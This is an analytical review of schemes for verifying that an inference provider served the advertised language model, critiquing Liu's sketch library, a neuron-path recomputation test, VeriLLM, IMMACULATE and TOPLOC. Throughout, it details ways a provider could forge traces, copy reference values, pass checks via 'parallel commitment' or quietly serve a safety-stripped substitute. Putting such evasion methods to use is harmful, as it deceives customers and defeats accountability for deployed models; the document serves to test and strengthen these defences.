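All these attackers ran some model. A provider could also make up a sketch from the public library without running one. Liu claims to rule this out with a proof that no invented sketch can score below 44.24 on Qwen3-1.7B, which is 29 times the threshold.

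Two small probes illustrate the argument. The first is from the earlier example, and the second has two different features.

| Probe | Feature | Reference μ | Noise σ | Penalty if missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 30 |
| A | 12 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 20 |
| B | 20 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 20 |
| B | 31 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 15 |

Suppose a sketch has room for two features. An empty sketch scores (30 + 20 + 20 + 15) / 4 = 21.25. The forger gets the lowest score by including feature 7 and one of the two features worth 20, each at exactly its reference value. The other two are missing, so the score is (20 + 15) / 4 = 8.75.

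The same reasoning applies to 96 probes and 32 features. For each feature, the forger calculates how much the total penalty would fall if the sketch included it. When a feature appears in several probes with different reference values, the best single value is their weighted median, with more weight on less noisy entries. The forger then keeps the 32 features with the largest reductions. Each feature contributes to the total separately, so this procedure finds the minimum. On Qwen3-1.7B the minimum is 44.24, not far below the blank score of 57.38, because 32 features can cover only a small part of the 1,472 that the library uses. On Gemma-2-2B the minimum is 221.6.

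Liu also derives a looser lower bound of 37.11. One step in the derivation treats the median penalty, 22.78, as the smallest penalty for a missing entry, although half of the entries have smaller ones. The exact minimum doesn't depend on that step.

The calculation is sound, but it applies to every sketch of 32 features, including a genuine one. If the verifier compared one sketch with all 96 probes, an honest provider would also score at least 44.24. In the toy example, M's own sketch for probe A contains features 7 and 12 and also scores at least 8.75, because it lacks the features of probe B. Yet on Qwen3-1.7B, the honest runs scored between 0.24 and 1.51 and the trained substitute scored 4.19, all below the supposed minimum of 44.24. On Gemma-2-2B, even the substitute with only a conversion scored 205.56, below the supposed minimum of 221.6.

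The simplest explanation is that the experiments used 96 sketches, one for each probe. M or a substitute would have run on each probe separately, and the verifier would have compared each result with the reference for that probe. This fits Liu's description of the references, which come from running M on the probe prompts. It also fits the low honest scores, since each sketch then needs to match only its own 32 entries.

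In that case the bound does not apply to the test that produced the results. A forger facing 96 separate comparisons can copy the published reference values for each probe into the matching sketch. The only remaining error comes from rounding to bf16, which changes a value by at most one part in 256. With an average μ/σ of 57.38, the score would be at most 57.38 / 256 = 0.22. That is below the lowest honest score, and the provider could get it with a table of about 18 kilobytes, without running M or any other model. Rejecting suspiciously low scores would not help, because the library also includes how much noise an honest run should have.

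This conclusion is an inference from the numbers in the preprint's first version. In the abstract of the third version, Liu still states that a closed-form bound limits a forger who never runs M. The scoring code would show whether the inference is correct, since it must match each sketch to its probe.

Either reading causes trouble for an audit of ordinary sessions. If the verifier compares a customer's session with all 96 probes, even an honest provider fails. If it compares each probe's sketch with that probe's own reference, it can audit only sessions in which the prompt is a probe, and a provider can recognise those. The score would also summarise 96 sessions, whereas the preprint's title refers to a single audited session. The library has only one set of 32 features for each probe, so a verifier that opened random positions within a prompt would need more references for those positions.

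### Secret probes

A forger can't copy references that it has never seen, so the natural fix is to keep some probes secret. Liu recommends rotating the library and reports two experiments in support. In the first, the forger built its best sketch from half of the probes. Over 50 random splits, the median score was 40.29 on the known half and 52.61 on the hidden half. But this forger again submitted one sketch for all the probes, so the experiment doesn't test a forger that copies references.

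In the second, Liu trained a white-box substitute on 64 public probes and tested it on 32 secret ones. It scored 54.56 on the public probes and 57.92 on the secret ones, and Liu concludes that it had not overfitted to the public probes. But both scores are close to the blank score, so the attack failed even on the probes it was trained on, and the test can't show whether secret probes would stop a successful attack. The substitute that reached 4.19 would have been a better choice, but Liu did not retrain it with some probes held back.

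Secret probes should still defeat simple copying. If half of the 96 were secret and the forger had nothing to submit for them, its score would be around 29, assuming the hidden half resembled the rest. The protection would not last, though, because the provider has to see a probe's prompt to answer it, and can then run M on that prompt once and store the sketch for next time. The verifier would need a steady supply of new probes that look like ordinary requests, with new reference values for each.

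At that point a fixed library has little advantage over computing a reference for whichever session the verifier picks. *DiFR* (2025), a method for checking inference despite numerical noise, computes a reference for each session by running a trusted copy of the model and comparing its output with the provider's. A variant that uses compressed activations distinguished 4-bit quantized models from the original almost perfectly after two output tokens. The provider can't copy these references from a public table, because they don't exist until someone runs the model on that session's text.

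## Testing opened values by recomputing them

A verifier that has M's weights can compute what every activation should be from the weights and the prompt, so it doesn't need a table of reference values. It could rerun all of M for each audit, but few customers have the hardware to run a 70-billion-parameter model. Anchuri and colleagues, in a paper accepted at the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning, recompute only one neuron in each layer, working back from the output to the input.

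The protocol uses two Merkle roots. One covers the weights of the model M and is published once, at the end of training, so the verifier can store a single hash in place of the model. The other is the usual root for the session's trace. The verifier's random number then determines a path through the network.

1. The path starts at a random neuron in the output layer.
2. The provider opens that neuron's activation, the activations of all its parents (the neurons that feed into it) and the weights on those connections.
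3. The verifier recomputes the neuron from its parents and compares the result with the opened activation.
4. The path moves to a random parent, and the check repeats until it reaches the input layer.

The verifier accepts if every comparison succeeds. It must also check that the opened input layer matches the customer's prompt. The paper's explanation relies on this check, but its pseudocode omits it, so an implementer would have to add it.

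The protocol also assumes that the root for the weights is correct. Anyone can recompute that root if M is public, but if M is secret, a provider could commit to the weights of M' under M's name and pass every later test.

### A path through a toy network

Consider a network with two neurons in each of three layers, where φ replaces negative numbers with zero:

$$h_1 = \phi(2x_1 + x_2), \quad h_2 = \phi(3x_1 - x_2)$$
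$$y_1 = \phi(h_1 + 2h_2), \quad y_2 = \phi(2h_1 - 3h_2)$$

For the prompt (1, 2), the hidden layer is (4, 1) and the output is (6, 5). Suppose the path starts at $y_1$. The provider opens the value 6, its parents 4 and 1, and the weights 1 and 2. The verifier computes 1 × 4 + 2 × 1 = 6, which matches. The path then moves to $h_1$, where the verifier computes 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4, which also matches. The inputs to $h_1$ are 1 and 2, the same as the prompt.

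Now suppose a dishonest provider wants $y_1$ to be 10. It could commit to any of these traces:

| Trace | Input | Hidden layer | Output | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1, 2 | 4, 1 | 6, 5 | Nothing |
| A | 1, 2 | 4, 1 | 10, 5 | $y_1$ |
| B | 1, 2 | 4, 3 | 10, 0 | $h_2$ |
| C | 1, 2 | 6, 2 | 10, 6 | $h_1$ and $h_2$ |
| D | 1.6, 2.8 | 6, 2 | 10, 6 | The match with the prompt |

In trace A, the provider changes only the output, and a path that starts at $y_1$ exposes the change. In trace B, the provider changes $h_2$ so that both outputs match their recomputed values, but half of all paths pass through $h_2$ and expose the change. Every path exposes the forgery in trace C. In trace D, every neuron matches the value recomputed from its parents, so only the comparison with the prompt reveals the forgery.

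If the output is false, at least one check must fail. When the inputs match the prompt and every hidden neuron matches its inputs, the hidden layer is M's. If every output neuron also matches the hidden layer, the output is M's. The only uncertainty is whether a random path includes a check that fails.

### Why isolated neurons are a poor test

Anchuri and colleagues first considered a simpler test, in which the verifier picks one neuron anywhere in the network and recomputes it. They rejected it because the traces of two models tend to differ mainly in the later layers. If the chosen neuron is in an early layer, the check will probably pass even when the final output is wrong.

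A forger could exploit the same weakness by confining all the errors to one layer. In a network of 32 equally wide layers, an isolated check has a 1 in 32 chance of testing that layer, and 32 independent checks all miss it 36% of the time. A path passes through every layer, so it cannot miss a layer in which every neuron is wrong.

If each neuron takes input from every neuron in the layer below, following a random path is the same as picking one random neuron per layer. Following a path still requires fewer openings than checking unconnected neurons, because the parents opened for one check already include the next neuron to be tested.

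### Trace separation

A path can catch a substitute only if its trace differs enough from M's. Anchuri and colleagues call this property trace separation. Let Δ measure the distance between two outputs or between two traces, and draw M, M' and the prompt x from fixed distributions. The models are separated if, with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon_{\text{sep}}$,

$$\Delta(M(x), M'(x)) \geq \delta_{\text{out}} \;\Rightarrow\; \Delta(\text{trace}, \text{trace}') \geq \delta_{\text{trace}}$$

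In other words, when the two models give clearly different outputs, their traces almost always differ clearly as well.

The second requirement is a good test. It must always accept M's own trace, and it may accept a trace at least $\delta_{\text{trace}}$ away with probability at most $\varepsilon_{\text{tst}}$. The soundness error, which is the probability that a false claim passes, then satisfies

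$$\varepsilon \leq \varepsilon_{\text{sep}} + \varepsilon_{\text{tst}}$$

A substitution goes undetected only if the traces are too similar or the test misses the difference. The paper uses 1% and 5% as example targets for these two error rates. If both are met, at most 6% of substitutions would pass. The paper describes how to estimate both rates but doesn't report estimates for its own models.

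The bound covers a provider that commits to the real trace of M', which the paper calls other-model soundness, unless the output of M' is close to M's. For an 8-bit copy that usually gives nearly the same answers, the difference in output may fall below $\delta_{\text{out}}$. Anchuri and colleagues argue that many applications can tolerate small deviations, though a customer who paid for full precision may disagree.

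### Experiments with substitute models

The first experiments used ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights. One copy learned to tell dogs from cats and another to tell dogs from squirrels. The researchers ran both on 3,522 pictures of dogs and followed 50 random paths for each picture. At each neuron, they measured the separation value, which is how far M's result moved when they replaced its inputs with the substitute's activations.

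The difference between the models' activation distributions, averaged over a path, never fell below 0.070 in 176,100 paths. It was almost zero in the first layer and largest in the middle layers. Two classifiers trained for the same task on different dog photographs were at least 0.081 apart, and two that learned to recognise similar breeds were at least 0.089 apart.

For language models, the chat version of Llama-2-7B served as M and the base version as M'. Their weights differ by about 5% on average. Over 25 text sequences, the mean separation value rose from about 0.013 in the first of the 32 blocks to 0.267 in the last, with a median of 0.105.

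These results support the idea that even closely related models leave different traces. But base Llama-2-7B needs as much computation as the chat version, so substituting it would save the provider nothing. A smaller model produces a trace of a different shape, which the verifier would reject. To save money with a smaller model, the provider would have to forge a trace, and other-model soundness does not cover forgery. The sample is also so small that even if the test catches a substitute in all 25 sequences, the true miss rate could be as high as 11% at the 95% confidence level.

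### Three attempts at forgery

Anchuri and colleagues tried three ways to forge a trace. The first used gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, to search for inputs that would lead to a given output. They tried it on Llama-2-7B and on a tiny network that classifies iris flowers. The second worked backwards from the tiny network's output, using approximate inverses of its weight matrices to guess the values in earlier layers.

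The third was a swap attack on Llama-2-7B. The attacker exchanged the scores of the most and least likely next tokens, then adjusted the activations just after the input layer until the model produced the swapped scores.

The paper reports that all three failed. In the search for inputs to Llama-2-7B, the separation value never fell below 0.373 across about 3.5 million path evaluations. The swap attack came closer, with a minimum of 0.031 and a mean of 0.041.

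But these distances do not show that the verifier would have caught the forgeries. At layer i, the separation value is

$$\left|\phi(a_{i-1}W_i) - \phi(\tilde a_{i-1}W_i)\right|$$

where a is the honest trace, ã the forged one and $W_i$ the weights of M. The first term is the honest activation, which the verifier doesn't have. The verifier's own check uses

$$\left|\tilde a_i - \phi(\tilde a_{i-1}W_i)\right|$$

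Trace D in the toy network shows the difference. Its separation values are 2 and 1 in the hidden layer and 4 and 1 in the output layer, but the verifier's check gives zero at every neuron.

The swap attack seems to produce a trace of this kind, because the attacker changes activations near the bottom and lets M compute the rest. Checks above the altered layer would pass whether the separation value was 0.031 or 3. A check at the altered layer would probably catch the attack, since the optimisation can change every number for the last token there, but the paper doesn't report how often it would.

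Another weakness of the search for inputs as a test of cheating is that it involves recovering M's activations from M's correct output, when a provider with the prompt and M's weights can compute them by running M. The experiment mainly shows that reconstructing a trace from its output is hard.

The results for substitute models are easier to trust. If a provider commits to the trace of base Llama, the verifier recomputes each neuron with the chat model's weights, which differ from the base model's throughout the network, so most checks should show some error. The paper measures neither this error nor the rounding differences between honest runs, so we can't tell which is larger.

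### One altered neuron

Overcoming the 1/N limit on finding one altered neuron in a layer of N takes a lot of data. For a layer of 4,096 neurons, the verifier would need 18,900 paths. Separate proofs for these paths, at 3.4 megabytes each, would total 64 gigabytes, which is several times the size of Llama-2-7B, so the verifier would do better to download the model and run it.

This kind of forgery saves the provider no money, however, because making all but one neuron match their parents takes nearly all of M's arithmetic. The danger comes from a provider that wants to give a particular false answer, perhaps to favour a product or suppress a fact. A provider that wants to save computation has to skip much more. If it skips 1% of the neurons in each of 192 blocks of activations and cannot guess the missing values, a path that tests one neuron in each block has about an 85% chance of finding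 a gap.

Full soundness, which must hold against any reply and any trace, remains open for language models. Anchuri and colleagues claim that their analysis extends "trivially" to full soundness for two-answer classifiers, since a cheating provider can only flip the answer. This doesn't follow, because the provider can still choose the trace freely and the 1/N limit applies to classifiers too.

More paths would help, and so would sampling more often from the layers where tampering has the most effect. Anchuri and colleagues say they have partial results on the second.

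### How much rounding to allow

The verifier must allow for rounding here too, but less in the path test than in a comparison of two complete runs. Each check starts from the provider's own opened inputs, so rounding differences do not build up from layer to layer. The verifier needs to allow only for rounding in one neuron's additions and for the final rounding.

The Llama experiments used FP16, a 16-bit format with finer steps than bf16. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring FP16 numbers are 1/1,024 apart, so rounding can change a value by almost 0.0005. Anchuri and colleagues suggest a tolerance of 0.0001 for the iris network and use the same figure as a noise floor in their general procedure. That would be too strict for FP16 because rounding alone can exceed it for any value above 0.25. A tolerance that grows with the size of the activation would make more sense.

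Any tolerance also lets a forger change values slightly without being caught. Suppose the toy network's outputs are the scores of two candidate tokens, and M gives the first 6 and the second 5. If the verifier allows an error of 0.13, the provider can commit to a hidden layer of (4.13, 0.87) instead of (4, 1). From that layer, the verifier computes outputs of 5.87 and 5.65. The provider claims 5.74 and 5.78, which are both within the tolerance, so the second token now scores higher. In a network with dozens of layers, a forger can make such changes in many more places.

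The experiments on the iris network suggest that the choice of tolerance matters even at small values. None of the traces reconstructed with matrix inverses came within 0.001 of the honest trace at every layer, but about 12% came within 0.01 and 73% within 0.1. For language models, there is no measurement of the error that an honest provider produces in the verifier's own check, so nobody can tell how tight the tolerance could be or whether it would let a quantized copy pass. Anchuri and colleagues leave quantized models to future work and warn that an adversary could exploit the coarser rounding in these models.

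### Time, and the cost of attention

Anchuri and colleagues compared the path test with zkLLM, a 2024 system by Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang that produces a cryptographic proof of the whole computation. They timed both with Llama-2-7B on the same desktop machine and took zkLLM's proof size from the zkLLM paper.

| | Path test | zkLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's extra time | 5.8 ms to commit, plus 0.007 ms per Merkle opening | 388.3 s |
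| Proof size | About 3.4 MB | 183 kB |
| Verification time | 12.44 ms | 2.36 s |

The provider's work is about 67,000 times faster with the path test than with zkLLM, but the proof is about 19 times larger. zkLLM also covers every step and keeps the weights secret, while the path test samples one neuron per layer and reveals the values it checks. *IMMACULATE* notes that zkLLM and similar systems require integer arithmetic, which current AI hardware handles inefficiently.

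The 3.4-megabyte figure may be too low, because the formula for a neuron assumes fixed connections. Language models also use attention, which mixes information from earlier tokens in proportions computed from the text. To recompute an attention result at one token, the verifier needs data from all the tokens before it. The reported size covers only one token's activations per tensor, so it seems to leave out this data. If the provider opened all of this data, called keys and values, for a 64-token session, it would add about 67 megabytes before compression.

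### When two servers disagree

The path test can miss a single altered neuron, but a second server that has run M can find it with certainty. Anchuri and colleagues describe a protocol for doing this when two servers claim different outputs and at least one of them is honest.

Each server lists all its activations in an agreed order and commits to the list. Every entry also contains a hash of the activations before it, so once the lists differ, they differ at every later position. A referee can therefore find the first disagreement by repeatedly halving the range.

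Suppose one server commits to the honest toy trace, 1, 2, 4, 1, 6, 5, and the other to trace B, 1, 2, 4, 3, 10, 0. They agree on the inputs and at position 3 but differ at position 4, so the first disagreement is at position 4, which is $h_2$. The referee computes 3 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 1 and rejects the second server, which committed to 3 there. Finding the first disagreement in a trace of 50 million activations would take about 26 rounds.

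This protocol avoids the 1/N limit, but somebody has to run M a second time, and both servers must produce identical bits. Two honest servers with different graphics processors could produce results that differ by a rounding error, and the referee would then wrongly conclude that one of them had cheated.

### Recomputing the whole session

Other schemes recompute everything but reduce the cost by working faster or auditing less often.

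| Scheme | What the provider commits to | What is recomputed | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path test | All the activations its checks need | One neuron per layer | 5.8 ms to commit |
| VeriLLM | The hidden states that machines pass on | The whole session, by several checkers | 3.5% of total response time |
| *IMMACULATE* | The scores behind each token choice | The whole session, in audits only | At most 1% of throughput, plus the audits |

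VeriLLM, the protocol of Wang and colleagues, saves time because the checkers already have the reply and can process the whole session in one parallel pass. A checker still does roughly as much arithmetic as the original machine, but it uses the hardware more efficiently.

Wang and colleagues claim a verification overhead of about 1% of inference. In their test with a 512-token prompt and a 128-token reply, the checkers' pass took 33 milliseconds of the 1.37-second total, or 2.4%, and the blockchain steps took another 1.1%. These measured times are more convincing than their formula for the 1% figure, which divides the length of the prompt by the length of the whole session and would give 80% for this test.

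To allow for rounding, VeriLLM examines the exponent and mantissa that a computer stores for each number. The exponent records which two powers of two the number lies between, and the mantissa records where it lies between them. The numbers 1.99 and 2.01 are close together but have different exponents, with mantissas near opposite ends of the range. A large gap between mantissas therefore suggests that two numbers are close if their exponents differ, but suggests a discrepancy beyond rounding if their exponents match.

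The main test accepts a hidden state if four conditions hold:

- fewer than 5% of the exponents differ;
- more than 75% of the pairs with different exponents have a large mantissa gap;
- more than 80% of the pairs with equal exponents have a small mantissa gap;
- the average difference is within 0.01 of zero.

Wang and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B on an Apple M4 and an Nvidia RTX 5090. Of 1,024 sampled values, 30 had different exponents in the two runs. When one run used a quantized copy of the model instead, the number rose to 170. The thresholds they selected caught 99.85% of attacks and rejected 1.9% of honest runs.

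At that false-alarm rate, a network running one such test per task on a million tasks a day would reject about 19,000 honest results. The rate also conflicts with the paper's completeness claim, which gives 0.1% as an example failure rate for honest runs. Small samples make false alarms more likely. In the paper's honest sample of 64 values, only three exponents differed, and two of those three pairs had a large mantissa gap. That is 67%, below both the 75% requirement and the relaxed 70% limit for checks on the blockchain. VeriLLM lets a rejected provider appeal to a larger group of checkers, which should correct many of these mistakes but requires extra work.

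*IMMACULATE* recomputes far fewer sessions. The provider first commits to M at full precision. For each reply, it also commits to the scores from which the model chose each token, about one kilobyte per token even for the largest open models. An auditor poses as an ordinary customer and reveals itself after receiving the reply. The provider must then run full-precision M over the session, forcing M to choose the same tokens so that the two runs stay aligned.

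The audit compares the two sets of token probabilities at each step using total variation distance. If one run gives two tokens probabilities of 70% and 30%, and the other gives 60% and 40%, the distance is 0.1. For Llama-3-70B, the distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of steps in honest bf16 runs. It exceeded 0.1 at 1.7% of steps for a copy using 8-bit arithmetic, and at 11% for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

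A request fails the audit if too many of its steps exceed a set distance. This test catches 42% to 99% of requests served by a smaller model, depending on the model and the type of question, but only 1.3% to 10.3% of those served with 8-bit arithmetic. Repeated audits make up for the low rate. If a provider cheats on 10% of requests and the test catches 1% of those, 3,000 audits give a 95% chance of at least one detection.

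This strategy depends on false alarms being very rare. The paper estimates a rate below one in 100,000 by extrapolating from the shape of the distribution's tail. The tests covered only a few thousand honest requests, none of which failed, so the estimate could be wrong if a live service produces a kind of noise absent from the tests.

Committing to the scores reduced throughput by at most 1%. Audits took 400 to 900 times as long as ordinary inference because the prototype runs full-precision M on a processor's secure enclave. If a reply takes ten seconds on a GPU, one audit takes more than an hour, and 3,000 audits a day would keep about 140 enclaves busy. A service with billions of requests could afford that. Using an enclave also requires the customer to trust the chip maker, although the abstract describes the framework as working without trusted hardware.

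Song's proof system works without an enclave and without the verifier rerunning M, but it is still slow, taking 450 seconds per proof for a very small model. *IMMACULATE* keeps its overhead low partly by assuming that a provider cheats only to save money. Its threat model excludes a provider that serves customers from M' and does extra computation to pass the audit.

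## Serving one model while committing another's trace

Recomputing opened values can show that M produced a trace, but not that M wrote the reply, because M can also process text that another model wrote. A dishonest provider can exploit this with parallel commitment.

1. A customer sends the prompt x, and the provider has M' write the reply y.
2. The provider feeds x and y together through M, which computes activations at every position, just as it would for a reply of its own.
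3. The provider builds a Merkle tree from this genuine trace and sends the root along with y.
4. The verifier picks random positions, and the provider opens them honestly.

Every authentication path leads to a root that the provider published in time. The hashes H(x) and H(y) in each leaf match the customer's copies, because the provider ran M on exactly that text. The opened values also match what M should compute, because M computed them.

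Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Australia is" and M' continues with "Sydney". M would have given "Canberra" a probability of 90% and "Sydney" 5%. M processes "Sydney" in the finished sentence like any other word. The only sign of a mismatch is in M's probabilities for the token after "is", and Liu's test doesn't compare those with the text.

Liu discusses this attack and concedes that the commitment does not prove that the provider computed the opened sketches from x and y. Even such a proof would not stop parallel commitment, because the provider does compute the sketches from x and y in that attack. To rule it out, the provider would have to show that M chose the tokens in y.

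Liu nevertheless claims in the preprint's main proposition that a leaf binds the features to "the committed M", but the protocol never commits to M. The leaf contains only M's name. Anchuri and colleagues publish a root for M's weights. Adding such a root to Liu's leaf would specify which M the name refers to, but it still wouldn't show which model produced y.

### What the deception costs

Liu argues that the attack saves almost nothing because the provider must still run M on every session. In a test on one Nvidia RTX 3090, with 200 prompts and 96-token replies, parallel commitment took 97% as long as honest service. Liu calls this one operating point and notes that it doesn't account for parallel hardware or any sharing of stored intermediate results. The preprint doesn't name the substitute model or report how much of the time each model took.

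Let c be the cost of an honest session, c' the cost of having M' write the reply, and v the cost of having M read the finished session. Parallel commitment costs

$$c' + v$$

This comparison omits encoding and hashing, which are the same for both providers. According to Liu's proof sketch, the cheating provider must do at least an honest forward pass of M. That pass takes v, the compute for reading, which can be far less than c, the compute for reading the prompt and writing the reply.

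A model writes a reply one token at a time, and for each token the processor has to fetch the model's weights from memory. For a model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each, that is 140 gigabytes per token, or 70 terabytes for a 500-token reply. When M reads a finished reply, it processes all the positions together, so the processor fetches the weights only about once. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), which describes a scheme for checking hidden states, reports that reading is up to 100 times faster than writing, a figure taken from earlier work on scheduling.

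VeriLLM measured the checkers' pass over the finished session at about 2.5% of the time needed to generate the reply. If M' needs a tenth of M's compute time, parallel commitment needs about 12.5% of the compute time of honest service.

Liu's 97% is so much higher that the substitute was probably not much faster than M. The substitute may have been Qwen3-0.6B, served in place of Qwen3-1.7B. Both have 28 layers, and when a GPU handles one small request at a time, the fixed delay in starting each layer's operations can take longer than the arithmetic. This is a guess, but if it is right, the 3% saving is weak evidence of how much a provider would save by replacing a 70-billion-parameter model with a 7-billion one.

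Batching reduces the savings from this cheat and can eliminate them. A busy service writes many replies at once, so each fetch of the weights produces a token for every customer in the batch. In a large enough batch, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, and reading a token with M takes about as much arithmetic as writing one. The cost v then approaches c, and parallel commitment costs more than honest service.

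Liu's choice of layer gives some of that advantage back. The sketches for Qwen3-1.7B come from layer 14 of 28, and those for Gemma-2-2B from layer 12 of 26. A provider that needs only the sketches can stop running M at that layer and skip about half of its arithmetic. The table assumes that M' takes a tenth as much compute as M.

| Situation | M' writes | M reads | Total, as a share of honest cost |
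|---|---|---|---|
| One request at a time, using VeriLLM's timing | 10% | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Very large batches, M runs in full | 10% | 100% | 110% |
| Very large batches, M stops halfway | 10% | 50% | 60% |

So even when batching favours the honest provider most, a cheating provider could still save about 40% under Liu's design. In that case, a substitute that costs half as much to run as M, as a quantized copy might, would save nothing. Committing to the last layer instead would force the provider to run all of M.

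Cost matters less to a provider that substitutes models for reasons other than saving money. Anchuri and colleagues give the example of replacing a safety-trained model with one that refuses fewer requests, and cite work that removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200. Another provider might advertise a model trained on licensed data but serve a better one trained on material it had no right to use. In both cases M' may cost as much as M, so the provider has no saving to lose. Parallel commitment then adds v to the provider's costs, perhaps only 2.5%, and hides the substitution.

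### The 11 attackers again

In Liu's comparison of 11 substitutes, the attackers answered from M and passed the SVIP-style check. Under pre-commitment, they committed to traces from M' and failed. Liu attributes the difference in results to the binding step, but the comparison omits the other two combinations of check and model.

| Model that supplies the evidence | Verifier asks after service | Provider commits first |
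|---|---|---|
| M' | Not run; would fail | All 11 failed |
| M | All 11 passed | Not run; would pass |

The outcomes of the missing runs are predictable because the scoring rule gives the same values the same score no matter when the provider fixes them. Attackers would have passed both arms if they used M in both, and failed both if they used M'. The 11-to-11 result therefore doesn't show that pre-commitment detects a substitution that an SVIP-style check misses.

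Pre-commitment raises the cost of this fraud. If the verifier audits 1% of sessions, a provider using parallel serving runs M on one session in 100, while a provider using parallel commitment has to run it on all 100. If v is 2.5% of the honest cost, the cost of running M rises from 0.025% to 2.5% of the honest cost, which is still small compared with a saving of 90%. If v is as large as c, it rises from 1% to 100% and the fraud loses money. How well pre-commitment deters this fraud therefore depends on v, which Liu does not report separately.

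### What TOPLOC checks

TOPLOC, developed at the AI company Prime Intellect, commits to the output of M's last layer. For every 32 new tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest values in the last hidden states and encodes them as a polynomial. The encoding takes 258 bytes, compared with 262 kilobytes for the full states of Llama-3.1-8B. The verifier runs M over the finished text in one pass and compares the largest values with the provider's, allowing for rounding.

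In tests with four models and 2,000 prompts, the check always passed when provider and verifier ran the same model and always failed when they ran different ones. It also caught three kinds of hidden instruction added to the prompt, including one to advertise a vitamin supplement. The margin between 8-bit and bf16 arithmetic was small, so Ong and colleagues expect to distinguish the two reliably only when the hardware and software match.

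In the TOPLOC paper, Ong and colleagues acknowledge that a provider can pass their check by writing the text with a small model and computing the hidden states with the large one. This is parallel commitment without a Merkle tree, and they described it about 15 months before Liu's preprint. They conclude that catching it would require inspecting how the provider chose the tokens, which they leave to future work. Liu describes TOPLOC as a check that the advertised model produced the served tokens, which is more than Ong and colleagues claim.

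The attack shares the name speculative decoding with a legitimate way to speed up a model. In the legitimate version, a small model drafts a few tokens and M processes them in one pass. M's probabilities determine which drafted tokens the provider keeps and what replaces the others, so the finished text follows the same distribution as text that M generates alone. *Lossless but Not Free* (2026) tested this with 100 prompts and detected no difference between the two distributions.

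In both cases a small model generates the text and M processes it, but in parallel commitment M's probabilities have no effect on the text. To distinguish the two cases, a check has to compare those probabilities with the served tokens.

### Checking the served tokens

To generate each token, M computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The provider's software then uses a random number to pick a token. The random numbers come from a starting value called the seed, so a verifier that knows the seed and M's probabilities can repeat each pick.

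In the example about Australia's capital, suppose the software draws a number between 0 and 1 and uses these ranges:

| Next token | Range under M | Range under M' |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0 to 0.90 | 0 to 0.50 |
| "Sydney" | 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.50 to 0.95 |
| Anything else | 0.95 to 1 | 0.95 to 1 |

If the number is 0.62, M produces "Canberra" and M' produces "Sydney". The verifier runs M over the served text, finds that 0.62 should have given "Canberra", and records a mismatch. A number of 0.30 gives "Canberra" under both models, so the verifier can't tell them apart from that draw. If the models disagree on 10% of draws, M' produces 30 tokens without a mismatch 4% of the time, and 100 tokens without one 0.003% of the time.

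The provider must not be able to choose the seed after it has the reply. For a one-word answer, it could easily find a seed that makes M' look like M. The customer can prevent this by sending a seed with the prompt.

*DiFR* includes one such method, Token-DiFR, which separated 4-bit quantized models from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens, with no extra work for the provider. The verifier can check all the tokens in one pass of M, so the audit takes little compute for the same reason that parallel commitment does. Committing to M's trace doesn't help the provider evade this audit, because the evidence is the text the customer already has.

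The verifier needs M's weights, and the ICML 2026 version of *DiFR* describes the method as one for open-weight models. The verifier must also allow for some variation between runs, which Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes. Feeding the served text to M limits the effect of rounding differences, because the verifier's copy continues from the served tokens even where it would have chosen a different one.

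*Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level*, also from ICML 2026, reports that Token-DiFR flagged honest 4-bit deployments of three small models as adversarial when the reference was full-precision. A customer who paid for full precision would want this flagged. But if the advertised model is a 4-bit copy, the verifier needs the same copy as its reference.

Legitimate speculative decoding can cause false alarms too, because it uses random numbers differently. With matching seeds, the two methods in *Lossless but Not Free* produced 9,209 and 9,214 tokens in total, so at least some replies differed even though the distributions agreed. A provider would therefore have to declare its sampling procedure as well as its seed.

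Some systems try to remove the need for tolerance. *EigenAI* (2026) fixes the seed and the software, and records the seed and sampling settings in a receipt. Across 10,000 runs on two machines with Nvidia H100 processors, hashes of the prompt, logits and tokens matched every time. The logits differed by about one part in ten million between an A100 and an H100, so the verifier needs the same type of processor as the provider. *LLM-42* (2026) generates tokens in the usual way, then replays them in a pass of fixed shape and releases them only after this check succeeds.

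*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, another ICML 2026 paper, reports that common inference software can be reproduced exactly without slower deterministic settings, provided that

 the verifier has the right information about the original run. If commercial services kept such records, a verifier could insist on identical tokens. A reply that passed at every position would then be the one M would have written with that seed, and the customer would have little reason to care which model drafted it.

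### Linking the trace to the text

A verifier that can't run M needs the opened trace to provide the link. In the general protocol of Anchuri and colleagues, the provider opens the output part of its trace, and the verifier accepts only if y is consistent with it. Their step-by-step description of the path test leaves out this comparison, so an implementer would have to add it.

For a language model, the output is defined as the list of probabilities, not the text. A reply can therefore be "consistent" with the output in a rather loose sense, since "Sydney" is a possible reply even if the distribution gives it only 5%. The verifier also needs the seed to check that sampling actually produced "Sydney".

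With that check in place, the provider would have to tamper with M's trace, for example by raising the logit for "Sydney". Llama-2-7B has 32,000 logits at each position, so a path that starts at a random one has only a 1 in 32,000 chance of finding a single altered logit. The verifier should instead compute all the logits itself. The provider could open the 8-kilobyte last hidden state at the position before the token, and the verifier could multiply it by M's output matrix. This takes about 131 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in well under a second, but the verifier needs a 262-megabyte copy of the matrix.

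If M' disagrees with M on 10% of draws, a verifier who checks 20 such openings will miss the substitution 12% of the time, and one who checks 44 will miss it about 1% of the time. To avoid detection, the provider would have to forge the hidden states, and the verifier would need the path test or a full recomputation to catch that. Liu's sketches can't support this check because they come from the middle of the model, and TOPLOC's 128 values are too few to compute the logits.

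### Hardware attestation

Liu suggests pairing the commitment with secure hardware, such as Intel's TDX or the confidential-computing mode of Nvidia's H100, but doesn't test this. The hardware signs a statement identifying the program running in its protected area, so the customer doesn't need M's weights.

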